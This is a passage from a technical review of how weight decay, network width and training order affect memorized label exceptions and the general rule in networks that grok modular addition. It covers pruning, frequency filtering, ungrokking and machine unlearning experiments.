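The finding that decay erases exceptions and the finding that wide networks keep them describe the same trade-off. Doshi and colleagues held the width at 500 in most runs and raised the decay until the exceptions reverted. Liu and Lu showed that the decay a network can withstand depends on its width. Their settings were also far apart:

| Experiment | Hidden neurons | Loss | Decay setting | Shrinkage per step |
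|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doshi and colleagues | 500 | squared error | 5 to 20, AdamW | 5 to 20% |
| Swaroop | 256 | cross-entropy | 1, AdamW | 0.1% |
| Liu and Lu | 17 to 4,097 | cross-entropy | 0.1 by default, AdamW | 0.01% |
| Wang and colleagues | 2,000 | cross-entropy | 0.0001 to 0.001, Adam with penalty | varies by weight |

In Doshi and colleagues' network, practically all exceptions reverted under a decay that shrank the weights 1,500 times as fast as Liu and Lu's default. Wang and colleagues' network kept its exceptions at a penalty of 0.0001. Their rule of thumb multiplies that penalty by 1,000, which gives 0.1, Liu and Lu's default.

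The same rule of thumb fails for Swaroop's network. It would equate a decay of 1 under AdamW with a penalty of 0.001. Wang and colleagues' network could not learn at that penalty, yet Swaroop's network fitted its training set. Apparently no decay setting has the same effect in every set-up. The effect also depends on the loss, the optimizer, the learning rate, the starting weights and the size of the training set. So none of these experiments gives a general threshold above which weight decay erases exceptions.

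In Doshi and colleagues' experiment, the strongest decay probably kept the network from fully fitting the ordinary sums, in addition to removing weights that the loss gradient did not maintain. By the result of Xie and Li described earlier, AdamW keeps every weight below 1 divided by the decay setting if training converges. The cap is 0.2 at decay 5 and 0.067 at decay 15. The exact solution for 500 quadratic neurons has weights of up to about 0.16, so at decay 15 the network could not use it at full strength. Its scores for ordinary sums would stay well below the target of 1, although the right answer could still score highest. Ordinary pairs would then keep producing large gradients throughout training and compete with the exceptions for the same limited weights. Under Liu and Lu's default the cap is 10, so this competition should hardly arise.

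The effect of width also depends on the activation function. Liu and Lu found that accuracy on unseen pairs stopped improving beyond a certain width for networks with quadratic neurons, but not for networks with ReLU neurons. They suspect that the symmetry of the quadratic function limits how a network can store wrong labels without disturbing the rule. Similarly, Doshi and colleagues' quadratic network generalized slightly worse with 5,000 neurons than with 500, while their ReLU network generalized much better.

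### Wrong labels are learned first

Liu and Lu found that in the first epochs of training, accuracy rose faster on the wrong labels than on the correct ones, and the gap was larger when fewer labels were wrong. This held for every optimizer they tried. It also occurred in a network trained to classify handwritten digits with 5% wrong labels, though only very briefly. After one full-batch step, that network reproduced 10.9% of the wrong labels and 2.9% of the correct ones. After the second step, it reproduced only 6.5% of the wrong labels and 46.3% of the correct ones.

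Liu and Lu explain this by the direction of the gradient. The gradients from the correctly and wrongly labelled examples point in partly opposite directions at first, but a gradient step still lowers the loss on both groups, and lowers it more for each wrongly labelled example than for each correctly labelled one.

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to a property of addition. Early in training, two examples reinforce each other if they share an input number and a label, because the network can raise that label's score whenever that number appears. Two correctly labeled examples never reinforce each other this way, because pairs with the same first number and different second numbers have different sums. A random label, however, sometimes matches the label of another example that shares an input number. In a full table with a tenth of the labels corrupted, an example with a random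 label is reinforced by about two others on average, and an example with a correct label by about 0.2.

The same count applies to the rule "never answer 0" if every pair that sums to 0 is labeled 1. The pair (5, 108) then has the label 1, as do (5, 109) and (6, 108), which really sum to 1 modulo 113. Each exception has two partners in the full table, the same as a random label, while most ordinary pairs have none. If the explanation is right, the network should learn this constraint well before it learns to add. Whether the constraint survives would then depend on what weight decay does to an existing memory.

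### From random labels to a constraint

None of these experiments trained a network to follow a deliberate constraint such as "never answer 0". That constraint's 34 exceptions would make up 0.9% of a training set of 3,830 pairs, whereas the lowest nonzero corruption level was 5% for both Doshi and colleagues and Swaroop, and Wang and colleagues used 10%. If all 34 exceptions reverted, training accuracy would fall only from 100% to 99.1%. That change is easy to overlook in a plot, so accuracy on the relabelled pairs would need to be plotted separately.

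The exceptions are probably helped to survive by being so few, because they aren't competing with a thousand others for the same neurons. Under the simplified formula, though, being few doesn't help exceptions survive if they share no storage. Swaroop's results also suggest that so few exceptions would do less damage to the rule.

Random labels also have no pattern, so these experiments can't test the prediction that exceptions with a common replacement answer withstand stronger decay. The only hint about structure comes from a side experiment by Liu and Lu that forced the network to use the same input weights for a and b. Such a network gives the same output for (2, 4) and (4, 2). It failed to memorize all of the exceptions at any width when the two orders had independent random labels, but memorized all of them once it was wide enough when both orders had the same wrong label. A network's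 architecture can therefore prevent it from memorizing some exceptions, regardless of weight decay. "Never answer 0" with 1 as the only replacement treats both orders alike, so this network could in principle store it. The network could store a version with a separate arbitrary answer for each pair only if both orders of a pair got the same answer.

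## Where a network stores its exceptions

In most of the arguments about weight decay so far, a memorized exception is a separate component from the Fourier circuit, and decay can shrink it independently. The forum discussions of grokking left open whether memories are separate in this way, and studying networks trained only on correct sums can't settle the question. In a network trained with wrong labels, researchers can remove a part and count how many exceptions disappear with it.

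Such experiments have produced evidence for both separate and shared storage, and cleanup would work differently in each case. If an exception is stored separately from the rule, weight decay can delete it without affecting the rule. If the exception uses the same neurons as the rule, the network may already compute the rule's label before it outputs the exception's label. A small change would then be enough to make the network revert to the rule's label, but removing every trace of the memory would be harder.

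### Scoring neurons by how periodic they are

Doshi and colleagues tried to recognize memorizing neurons from their weights alone. Each neuron in their two-layer network has three lists of 97 weights, one for the first number, one for the second and one for the candidate answers. In the exact solution for modular addition, every list is a wave that rises and falls regularly from 0 to 96. The inverse participation ratio (IPR) measures how close a list comes to this. A Fourier transform splits the list into components of sizes x₁, x₂ and so on, and the score is

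IPR = (x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ + …) / (x₁² + x₂² + …)²

If the list consists of n equal components, the score is 1/n. It therefore ranges from 1/97, when all frequencies are equally strong, to 1, when there is only one component. A neuron's IPR is the average score over its three lists.

A neuron that reacts only when the first number is 2 has a single nonzero weight in its list for the first number. That list contains every frequency in equal strength, so it scores 1/97. A pure wave scores 1, or 0.5 if the transform counts each wave as two components. Neurons that pick out individual numbers should therefore score lower than neurons in the Fourier circuit.

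Doshi and colleagues trained a network with 35% wrong labels and no weight decay, and its neurons' scores had two peaks, one low and one high. With a decay of 5, the scores shifted higher, and with a decay of 15, almost no low-scoring neurons remained. Doshi and colleagues conclude that decay converts memorizing neurons into neurons that compute the rule. But their histograms compare finished networks, so they don't show whether any particular neuron changed roles.

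BatchNorm, the layer that rescales each neuron's output, instead left the low-scoring neurons in place even when the exceptions reverted. It gave them smaller multipliers than it gave the periodic neurons, so the memories they stored lost their influence on the answers.

### Removing neurons one at a time

To test whether the low-scoring neurons really hold the exceptions, Doshi and colleagues took the network trained without decay, which had learned the rule and kept its exceptions. They removed its neurons one by one, in two different orders:

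| Order of removal | Exceptions | Ordinary training pairs | Unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest IPR first | accuracy falls steadily | accuracy stays high | accuracy stays high |
| Highest IPR first | accuracy stays high longest | accuracy falls sooner | accuracy falls |

Removing the lowest-scoring neurons first made overall training accuracy level off at about 65%, the share of training pairs with correct labels. Pruning could therefore delete the exceptions and keep the rule. Across widths from 500 to 10,000, with 40 runs for each, the number of neurons needed to keep generalizing grew more slowly than the width.

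The removal was repeated on networks trained with weight decay. At decay 5, where some exceptions had reverted, removing neurons in order from most to least periodic raised accuracy on the exceptions. The network still stored answers it no longer gave, and these reappeared once the rule's neurons stopped outweighing them. At decay 15, accuracy rose only slightly, near the end of the removal, because few memorizing neurons were left. Moderate decay therefore caused reversions without erasing the memories, and only much stronger decay came close to erasing them.

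Even in this network, the neurons' roles weren't fully separate. In the exact solution, each neuron adds unwanted terms to the scores, such as those that depend on a − b, and these cancel only when the contributions of many neurons are summed. In networks with little or no decay, the low-scoring neurons help to cancel them. Removing these neurons hardly affects which answer scores highest, but it makes the scores less exact, and in the network without decay the loss on unseen pairs rose and fell as more of them were removed. With strong decay, the periodic neurons cancel the unwanted terms themselves, using weaker extra frequencies.

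Image classifiers also seem to rely on few neurons for each memorized example. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on data with 10% of the labels wrong. For one image at a time, they removed the most important neurons until the network's answer changed. This often took only about five neurons for a mislabelled image, roughly a third as many as for a correctly labelled one. These neurons were scattered over many layers.

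Maini and colleagues also found a way to force separate storage. They reserved some neurons for memorization and assigned a fixed few of them to each training image, switching on only those few when the network trained on that image. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, switching off all the reserved neurons after training cut accuracy on mislabelled images from 99% to 3%, with little effect on correctly labelled ones. A trainer could use the same method to keep a constraint in known neurons. But those neurons would get their loss gradient from very few examples, which, by the earlier threshold argument, should make the constraint easier for weight decay to erase.

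### Filtering frequencies inside each neuron

Liu and Lu looked for the rule inside individual neurons. Their procedure, which they call frequency filtration, has four steps:

1. Take the Fourier transform of a neuron's 113 output weights and find the strongest frequency.
2. Keep only that frequency in the output weights and in the neuron's two lists of input weights.
3. Do this for every neuron, and build one network from the parts kept and another from everything left over.
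4. Test the two networks separately, each with the original offsets on the answer scores.

The first network produced the near-perfect accuracy on unseen pairs mentioned earlier, after training with 80% wrong labels. The network built from the leftovers still reproduced many of the wrong labels and did poorly on unseen pairs. So the same network held both the rule and the exceptions, but in different frequencies. Swaroop's network may have been in a similar state, since it failed on unseen pairs while having much of the general algorithm in its weights.

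Selecting whole neurons recovered much less of the rule. Liu and Lu ranked the neurons by IPR, or by a measure of the largest contribution a neuron could make to any answer's score, and kept the number of top-ranked neurons that gave the best accuracy on a separate validation set. This helped mainly when there were few wrong labels. Filtering the frequencies of the selected neurons still gave lower accuracy than filtering the whole network, so the discarded neurons must have contained part of the rule.

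Liu and Lu's test was more demanding than the pruning test of Doshi and colleagues, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Doshi and colleagues' network already answered nearly all unseen pairs correctly, so its periodic neurons only had to keep computing the rule that produced those answers. Liu and Lu had to recover a rule whose effect on the answers was hidden by training on up to 80% wrong labels. Strongly periodic neurons can be enough to compute the rule in one network even if many less periodic neurons also hold parts of it in another. The networks also differed in activation function and loss, so the share of wrong labels may not fully explain the different results.

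In wide networks, Liu and Lu found two groups of neurons that didn't overlap. One gave the best accuracy on unseen pairs, and the other was the smallest group, counted from the bottom of the ranking, that reproduced the wrong labels to a set standard. But a neuron most useful for one purpose can still hold information about the other.

Liu and Lu point out two limits of frequency filtering. First, it isn't an exact decomposition, because the two filtered networks' outputs don't add up to the original's. For example, a ReLU neuron with inputs of 3 and −2 outputs 1, but if one network receives the 3 and the other the −2, their outputs are 3 and 0, which sum to 3. Second, the method requires knowing in advance that the rule is periodic. The same limit affects ranking neurons by IPR, which brought no noticeable improvement on modular multiplication, whereas ranking them by the size of their contribution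 did.

They also replaced the trained network's ReLU activation with squaring, or with a mirror-image ReLU that responds only to negative inputs. Accuracy on unseen pairs stayed the same or improved, but the network lost many of the memorized wrong labels. So only the exceptions depended on the exact shape of the neurons' response, which shows that the rule and the exceptions can differ in robustness even when they share neurons.

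Liu and Lu applied a simpler filter to a transformer, keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in its output weights. Accuracy on unseen pairs rose from 76.8% to 87.8%, while accuracy on ordinary training pairs fell only from 100% to 98.1%. Accuracy on the exceptions fell from 100% to 36.8%. Modulo 113, there are only 56 different frequencies apart from a constant, so keeping 20 leaves a lot of room for memorized answers.

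### Separating directions without knowing the rule

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) uses a method that doesn't require knowing the rule. It splits each weight matrix into directions and ranks them by curvature, which measures how sharply the loss, averaged over many examples, rises when the weights move along a direction. Directions that many examples use have high curvature, while moving along a direction that serves a single memorized example sharply raises the loss on that example but barely changes the average.

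They trained an image classifier with 86 million parameters on ImageNet, with random labels on 10% of the training images. Then they deleted the low-curvature directions from parts of two layers:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly labelled images: trained label given | 81.6% | 3.5% |
| Randomly labelled images: true label given | 10.5% | 66.5% |
| New images: correct label given | 67.0% | 71.7% |

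After the edit, the network predicted the true labels for most of the memorized images, and its accuracy on new images improved. The edit required no list of wrong labels, although Merullo and colleagues used such labels to choose which layers to edit. A memory can thus be separable along directions in the weights even if no neuron is devoted to it.

Weight decay should have a milder version of the same effect. Near a minimum, the loss is approximately quadratic, and a decay penalty of strength λ shrinks the weights along a direction with curvature h to h/(h + λ) of their original size. With λ = 0.01, weights along a direction with curvature 1 keep 99% of their size, while those along a direction with curvature 0.001 keep only 9%. The calculation doesn't carry over directly to AdamW, which rescales the gradients, but it shows why the rule can survive a penalty that nearly erases a memory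 used for only one example.

Merullo and colleagues also trained classifiers with decay settings from 0.05 to 0.6. Stronger decay tended to separate memorized from ordinary images more sharply, with a big jump around 0.3. But the classifier in the table, which was trained with a decay of 0.3, still reproduced 81.6% of its random labels, so decay helped separate the memories without deleting most of them.

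Directions that few examples use can also hold useful skills. The same kind of edit to a language model left its logical reasoning scores almost unchanged but reduced its arithmetic scores to about 70% of their earlier level.

### The rule label inside a memorized exception

A network may contain the rule without using it on the exceptions. It could instead go straight from the question to the memorized answer. Researchers can check this only by looking at the network's internal activity while it answers an exception.

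Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, studied image classifiers trained on partly shuffled labels. They built a simple probe that compares the activity in one layer with the typical activity for each class and picks the best match. Although the probe used the same shuffled labels, it was often far more accurate than the network on new images. The largest relative improvement was 189%, for a network trained on pictures of clothing. The layers had therefore kept information about the true classes that the network's output didn't reflect.

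Probes can mislead, though, because they also learn from the labels used to build them. When Ketha and Ramaswamy used shuffled labels to build probes on networks trained with correct labels, the probes in some cases reproduced many of the shuffled labels. The evidence is more convincing if the network's own output weights, applied to an intermediate layer, produce the rule label.

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, did this with small transformers on ordinary four-digit addition. They trained on 40,000 sums of numbers between 1,000 and 4,999, and gave 5% of them wrong answers that differed from the correct sum in every digit. The finished network was nearly perfect on the wrong answers, the ordinary sums and unseen sums. Du and colleagues then applied its output weights to the activity in earlier layers and checked which leading digit came out for the memorized exceptions:

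| Position in the network | Correct leading digit | Memorized leading digit |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 | about 50% | about 10% |
| Layer 3 (final) | about 0% | about 100% |

On many exceptions, the network computed at least the start of the correct sum, then replaced it in the final layer. Du and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger network that they trained from scratch on this task, using the architecture of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion parameters.

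They also trained transformers on questions that require two facts. For example, answering "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" requires the facts that Adam's mentor is Drew and that Drew has a crush on Helen. Of the 6,400 training questions, 320 had a wrong answer. At layer 5 of 8, a trained probe found the correct person on more than 30% of these memorized exceptions, compared with 5% for guessing. This is weaker evidence than the addition result because it relies on a trained probe and the effect is smaller.

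### Tests of whether exceptions use the rule's computation

Du and colleagues tested whether the rule label helps produce the exception or is only a by-product. In the two-fact task, they removed the information about the middle person, Drew in the example, from one layer at a time. A lookup table that went straight from the question to the memorized answer wouldn't need that information. But the network became much less likely to give its memorized answers, especially when the information was missing from layer 2. The removal reduced correct answers on unseen questions even more.

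The connections inside the network that mattered for exceptions overlapped heavily with those that mattered for unseen questions, and the rule's connections were often a subset of the ones used for exceptions. The measured overlap is approximate because each connection's importance was estimated from gradients, without testing every one directly.

Disabling attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information between positions in the input, showed that the memorized exceptions were spread across heads. For addition, disabling the heads that read the thousands digits badly damaged the rule and damaged the exceptions less. Disabling the heads that read the hundreds digits damaged the exceptions about as much but barely affected the rule. The network seems to have recognized an exception from many partial clues, and it could often still produce the answer when some were missing.

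The final change was visible in individual neurons. The network had memorized 6108 as the answer to 3536 + 4028, when the correct answer is 7564. Before it memorized this, one neuron responded strongly to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. Afterward, the neuron's overall pattern was similar but noisier, and its activity on this sum had dropped from 2.07 to 0.18. Du and colleagues call such small departures from an existing pattern "outlier heuristics".

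To test whether these shifts caused the wrong answers, the researchers left the later network's weights unchanged but replaced its neurons' activity, one layer at a time, with that of an earlier copy that still answered the exceptions by the rule. Replacing activity in the higher layers removed most of the support for the memorized answers, while accuracy on unseen sums was 100%. The researchers also tried supplying the correct first digit of a memorized sum. The network then completed the correct answer almost perfectly, although its training data had never contained that answer.

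If a network stores exceptions like this, weight decay only has to weaken the final correction for the network to return to the rule's answer. Pruning would be a poor way to remove the exception for 3536 + 4028, because the network also uses that neuron for thousands of ordinary sums. Decay shrinks weights but leaves the neuron in place, and gradients from the ordinary sums restore whatever the rule needs. Decay might therefore undo the correction without damaging the rule, although any part of the memory stored in weights that the rule keeps large could remain.

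Du and colleagues did not test the effect of weight decay, and they studied small networks doing ordinary addition in digits rather than modular addition with a Fourier circuit. Their results show that a network can build exceptions on top of a rule, but not that a network that groks must do so.

### Whether the rule or the exceptions come first

The order of learning may explain part of the disagreement about storage:

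| Study | What the network learned first | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Doshi and colleagues | all training labels, including the exceptions | the rule, after which exceptions reverted under strong decay |
| Liu and Lu | the exceptions, slightly ahead of ordinary pairs | ordinary pairs, then the rule much later |
| Du and colleagues | the rule, which the network also applied to the exceptions | the exceptions |

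By step 4,000, Du and colleagues' addition network gave the correct sum for close to 100% of the exceptions. It began to memorize the wrong answers only after step 5,000, so the memorization could use the rule's intermediate results from the start. A network that groks, by contrast, has to memorize its exceptions before it has a rule, so at first the memory of "2 and 4 make 3" must produce the answer 3 without help. After grokking, that memory must also outweigh the circuit's score for 1, the rule's answer, so the way it is stored has to change at least somewhat.

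None of these studies tracked how individual exceptions were stored through grokking. An exception's memory might stay in its own neurons and grow stronger, or it might become a correction to the circuit. Batch size may also affect the order of learning. Liu and Lu argue that exceptions get their early lead because every full-batch step includes all of them, and that small batches would weaken that lead. Du and colleagues trained on batches of 2,048 sums out of 40,000.

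If order does determine storage, it matters when a trainer introduces a constraint. Exceptions present from the start would be more likely to get their own neurons, while those added after the network has learned the rule would be more likely to become late corrections that use the rule's neurons. Training the same network in both orders would test this, but nobody seems to have done so with exceptions in modular addition.

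### A constraint may not look like a memory

IPR identifies neurons that aren't periodic, which works for random wrong labels because they have no pattern. But a network can store "never answer 0, answer 1 instead" in the Fourier circuit itself. The edit described earlier does this by changing only two of each neuron's 113 output weights. If all 113 weights formed a pure wave before the edit, their IPR falls by at most about 7%.

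Every neuron would then still look like part of the rule. Removing the low-scoring neurons would leave the constraint in place, and removing the high-scoring ones would destroy both the rule and the constraint. Liu and Lu's frequency filter would remove the constraint, because it replaces the altered output weights with a pure wave, which restores the score for answer 0. If the network instead suppressed 0 by lowering that answer's offset, the filter would not remove the constraint, because Liu and Lu keep the original offsets in both of their filtered networks.

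## What happens when the exceptions leave the training data

In the experiments so far, the exceptions stayed in the training data, so the loss gradient could restore the network's memory of them whenever weight decay weakened it. But a trainer could teach a restriction early and then continue training without it. The theory of weak decay doesn't guarantee that the network would then keep the restriction. No published experiment seems to have tried this with exceptions in modular addition. We can calculate how quickly an unused memory should shrink, and a few experiments on related changes show what else can happen.

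### How fast an unsupported memory shrinks

At the settings that Nanda and colleagues used, AdamW multiplies a weight that gets no gradient from the loss by 0.999 per step, which halves it every 693 steps. Each of their epochs was a single step, so we can compare this half-life directly with the phases of their main run:

| Phase | Steps | Half-lives | Share of an unsupported weight left | Share of a two-weight memory left |
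|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 1,400 | 2.0 | 25% | 6% |
| Circuit formation | 8,000 | 11.5 | 0.03% | 0.00001% |
| Cleanup | 4,600 | 6.6 | 1% | 0.01% |

If a trainer removed an exception from the training data just as cleanup began, a weight that served only that exception would shrink to 1% of its size by the end of cleanup. If the trainer removed the exception at the end of memorization, the weight would shrink to about 1/3,000 of its size before cleanup started. The last column covers a memory whose strength is the product of two weights, such as one leading into a neuron and one leading out. Both weights shrink, so their product shrinks twice as fast.

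The network's answer would change well before the memory disappeared. Suppose a two-weight memory adds 17.2 to the score of the required answer, and the rule label would lead by 15 without it. The memory's contribution falls below 15 after 68 steps, and the network reverts to the rule label, but the contribution takes about 2,300 steps to shrink to 1% of its original size.

If an exception is removed from the training data before the circuit forms, no part of the network computes the rule label for that pair yet, so even a weak memory might keep the trained answer as the output. The network would then revert to the rule label when the circuit's growing score for that label exceeds the memory's shrinking score for the trained answer.

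All these figures are arithmetic, not measurements. They apply only to weights that the remaining data don't use at all.

The toy model from the theory of weak decay behaves the same way. Its output for its one exception was 11, with 1.09 from the shared weight and 9.91 from the exception's memory. Once the exception leaves the data, its memory shrinks freely. The output falls to 4.7 after a time of 1/λ and to 1.5 after 3/λ, close to the ordinary target of 1. The shared weight barely changes, from 1.09 to 0.99.

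While an exception is in the training data, weight decay has to overcome the loss gradient to erase it. In the sample run for forgetting in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, decay was strong enough to pull training accuracy from a peak of 94.8% down to 20.4%, even though every example was still in the data. Once the exception is removed, any amount of decay will eventually erase it, and the strength of the decay only determines how long that takes. At PyTorch's default decay, a weight that the loss gradient no longer maintains would still have 67% of its size after 40,000 steps, the length of Nanda and colleagues' run.

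Many training runs change the learning rate, so a single half-life doesn't describe them. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) instead uses the "cumulative weight decay", which multiplies the shrinkage factors of all the steps between two points in training. The paper argues that once this product reaches zero, the weights no longer contain the updates from the earlier point, and the model should no longer depend on the examples it saw then. But training computes later updates from weights that still contain the earlier ones, so some information about an old example could pass into newer updates and outlast the original.

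### Why a real memory may last longer or fail sooner

Weights that the exceptions share with ordinary sums don't decline this way, because those sums still produce a gradient that maintains them. If an exception uses a neuron that fires for no other pair, that neuron's weights get no gradient after the exception is removed, and the calculation applies. If the exception is a small correction inside a neuron of the Fourier circuit, as Du and colleagues found in ordinary addition, the neuron stays at full strength. The correction might survive with it, or the gradient from the ordinary sums might remove it faster than decay would.

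AdamW rescales gradients, so a small but steady gradient can move a weight by almost the full learning rate of 0.001 per step. At a decay of 1, a weight of 0.1 loses only 0.0001 per step to decay. An ordinary sum that shares the weight with an exception could therefore easily offset this decay, even if it uses the weight only a little.

A constraint stored in the circuit might not decay. Suppose a trainer teaches "never answer 0, answer 1 instead" with 34 pairs and then drops them. No remaining training pair has a sum of 0, so 0 is always a wrong answer, and training keeps pushing its score down. If the network has an adjustable offset for each answer, it can lower the offset for 0. The ordinary data would then maintain the restriction without the 34 pairs.

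Without such an offset, the ordinary data could instead make the network relearn the forbidden answer, although no example shows it. Each of the circuit's waves averages zero over the 113 possible sums. If the network builds the score for 0 entirely from these waves, lowering that score on the other 112 sums must raise it where the sum is 0. Nanda and colleagues' transformer has no offsets in its output table, though its neurons could supply an equivalent constant. This argument follows from the form of the circuit, and none of the experiments has tested it.

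Reversion doesn't require weight decay either. In *When Data Falls Short*, the weights keep growing without decay. If some of this growth strengthens the circuit while an exception's memory stays the same size, the rule label eventually gets the higher score. The memory would be intact but too weak to determine the answer.

Trainers who want to keep a restriction could change how decay works. *Learning to Forget* (2026) cites Hanson and Pratt's 1988 observation that uniform decay shrinks all weights equally, regardless of importance. The paper's own method adapts the decay during training. But if such a method measures importance by the current loss, it won't specifically protect an exception that has left the data. The paper also mentions penalties that pull the weights toward an earlier solution instead of toward zero. These seem better suited to keeping a restriction, since the earlier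 solution contains it.

The trainer could also keep showing the exceptions occasionally. If an exception appears in one step out of ten, its average gradient is about a tenth of the usual size. In the simplified formula for plain gradient descent, this would lower the highest weight decay at which the exception stays memorized by a factor of ten.

### Ungrokking: losing the rule instead

When data are removed from the training set, weight decay can also erase the general rule. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. Based on circuit efficiency, they predicted that a network that has learned the rule should lose it if memorizing the small training set takes a smaller weight norm than the Fourier circuit.

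The networks first trained on all 12,769 pairs of addition modulo 113, then continued on a small part of the table. One set of 70 runs used seven subset sizes from 390 to 1,494 pairs, or 3 to 12% of the table, with ten random seeds each. Test accuracy started at 100% in every run. It fell to nearly zero when the remaining set was small enough, and settled between zero and 100% at intermediate sizes. Training accuracy stayed at 100% throughout, so it gave no sign of the drop.

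Neural networks often lose old skills when they train on new data, usually because the new examples overwrite what they learned from the old ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The ungrokking runs added no new examples. The network had already answered the remaining pairs correctly, and removing the others was enough to make it forget how to add.

In this explanation, weight decay drives the network to abandon the rule, because the rule already fits the remaining examples and the loss alone would do little to dislodge it. But stronger decay did not make the networks forget more. Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment on nine other tasks from modular arithmetic and the reordering of objects, with 100,000 steps of further training. Test accuracy dropped in many cases, often to nearly zero, and for most tasks the training set size at which it dropped did not depend on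 decay strength.

The rule's influence on the scores also fades gradually as the remaining set gets smaller. Varma and colleagues split the score of the correct answer into a part that fits the circuit's waves and a remainder, which they attributed to memorization. The ratio between the two changed steadily with the size of the set, over six orders of magnitude. They warn that this split tends to count some of the memorization as part of the circuit. Still, it suggests that a network with low test accuracy can retain anything from a fairly strong remnant of the rule to almost none.

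The starting point affected final training loss as well as test accuracy. In every run, networks that started from the rule reached a lower training loss than networks that started from random weights on the same data.

Ungrokking shows that weight decay favours whatever fits the current training data with the least weight, whether or not that is a general rule. If a trainer removes 34 exceptions and keeps thousands of ordinary sums, the rule needs little weight for the number of sums it fits, while the memories of the exceptions add weight without improving the fit. If the trainer instead continued with only the 34 pairs, all labelled 1, the solution with the least weight would be to answer 1 to everything, and the network would probably keep the exceptions and forget how to add. Nobody has run this second experiment, but the prediction follows from the same reasoning.

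### Behaviour that the training data never test

A network can also change its behaviour on inputs it was never trained on, even when its training data stays the same. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of parentheses. Two rules fit the training data equally well. One accepts any string with as many opening as closing parentheses. The other also requires them to be properly nested, so that no parenthesis closes before it opens.

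Li and colleagues then tested the networks on 1,000 strings with equal numbers but faulty nesting, where the two rules disagree. There were 90 networks each with one, two and three layers, trained with weight decay of 0, 0.001 or 0.01. All of them reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the kind they had trained on.

On the test strings, some of the one-layer networks followed neither rule. They accepted every string that began with an opening parenthesis and rejected the rest. On the training data, this shortcut is right for every acceptable string but for only half of the others, so these networks must have used a more accurate method there. Of the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay, 18 used the shortcut on the unfamiliar test strings. All 60 trained with decay followed the counting rule.

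Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut is a "vestigial circuit", a mechanism that the network needed early in training and later suppressed on familiar inputs, but that remains unless weight decay removes it. Many one-layer networks did seem to use the shortcut for a time during training. But this explanation is still a hypothesis, because the researchers identified the shortcut by its effect on the answers and did not track its weights during decay.

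The decay also looks too weak to have erased the shortcut just by shrinking its weights. Training used one million examples at a learning rate of 0.0001, so there were at most a million steps. If the decay was decoupled, as in AdamW, a weight changed only by decay would have kept at least 37% of its size at a decay of 0.01 and at least 90% at 0.001. Either the optimizer applied decay in another form, or weak decay was enough to make the network switch from one solution to another during training. The half-life calculation doesn't explain the difference between 18 out of 30 and 0 out of 60, which is hard to attribute to chance.

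The shortcut happened to make networks reject strings that began with a closing parenthesis, which were about 55% of the faulty strings in the test. The networks trained with decay accepted nearly all of them. If the developer had wanted proper nesting, decay would have removed an accidental safeguard without changing accuracy on familiar strings. In a network that adds, a constraint on pairs that no longer appear in training would be just as easy to lose unnoticed.

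The effect of weight decay on behaviour varied with the number of layers. Decay made the counting rule more common among networks with one or three layers, but made the nesting rule more common among those with two. It also made some attention heads that interfered with the nesting rule more common. These heads focused on different positions depending on whether the string's last parenthesis broke the nesting, and switching off the learned attention patterns in networks that had them made those networks follow the nesting rule better. So weight decay can't be relied on to remove every feature that does harm outside the training data.

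### Deliberate unlearning after grokking

If grokking separates what a network has learned into more independent parts, specific memories should be easier to remove afterwards. Liang and Li (2025) tested this in *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners* using machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of chosen training examples without retraining the network from scratch.

Their main experiment used two kinds of image classifier on CIFAR-10. They chose two of the ten classes and tried to make the network forget 15% or 50% of the training images in them. They applied the same methods to a copy saved before late generalization and to one saved after it. The table gives results for the larger classifier, a ResNet, when it had to forget 15%:

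| Method | Accuracy on images to forget, before grokking | Accuracy on images to forget, after grokking | Accuracy on new images, after grokking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 100% | 80.7% |
| Raise the loss on them (gradient ascent) | 75.6% | 70.9% | 80.4% |
| Raise it on them, lower it on the rest | 57.3% | 47.1% | 76.0% |
| Teach a copy to differ on them (SCRUB) | 85.4% | 79.5% | 81.9% |
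| Add noise to the weights they depend on (Fisher) | 83.6% | 80.4% | 80.9% |
| Train further on the other images only | 97.3% | 90.1% | 70.7% |

Liang and Li count lower accuracy on the forgotten images as better forgetting, and by that measure the grokked network did better with every method. But these images had ordinary labels, and the network still trained on others from the same classes, so a network that had never seen them should classify them about as accurately as any new image. When Liang and Li retrained a network from scratch without the chosen images of house numbers, it got 84.0% of them right and 84.6% of new ones. Judged against retraining, SCRUB and the noise method came close to true forgetting in the grokked network, while gradient ascent went too far and caused errors on images the network could have classified without memorizing them.

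Most of these methods use the examples to be forgotten and actively work to erase what the network learned from them. Weight decay doesn't target old exceptions, so the closest comparison is further training on only the other images. After that training, accuracy was 90.1% on the images to be forgotten and 70.7% on new images, so much of the memory apparently survived.

Even this comparison is unreliable. The same further training cut the earlier network's accuracy on the images it was training on from 79% to 30%, although training should raise that accuracy. The settings were probably disruptive, so we can't attribute the grokked network's drop from 100% to 90.1% to weight decay.

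A membership inference attack can reveal traces of forgotten images that accuracy doesn't show. It uses a network's outputs to guess whether an image was in the training data. After SCRUB had removed half of the images in the two classes, the attack scored 0.842 on the earlier network and 0.677 on the grokked one. Chance is 0.5, so the grokked network kept less of a trace of the forgotten images, but still some.

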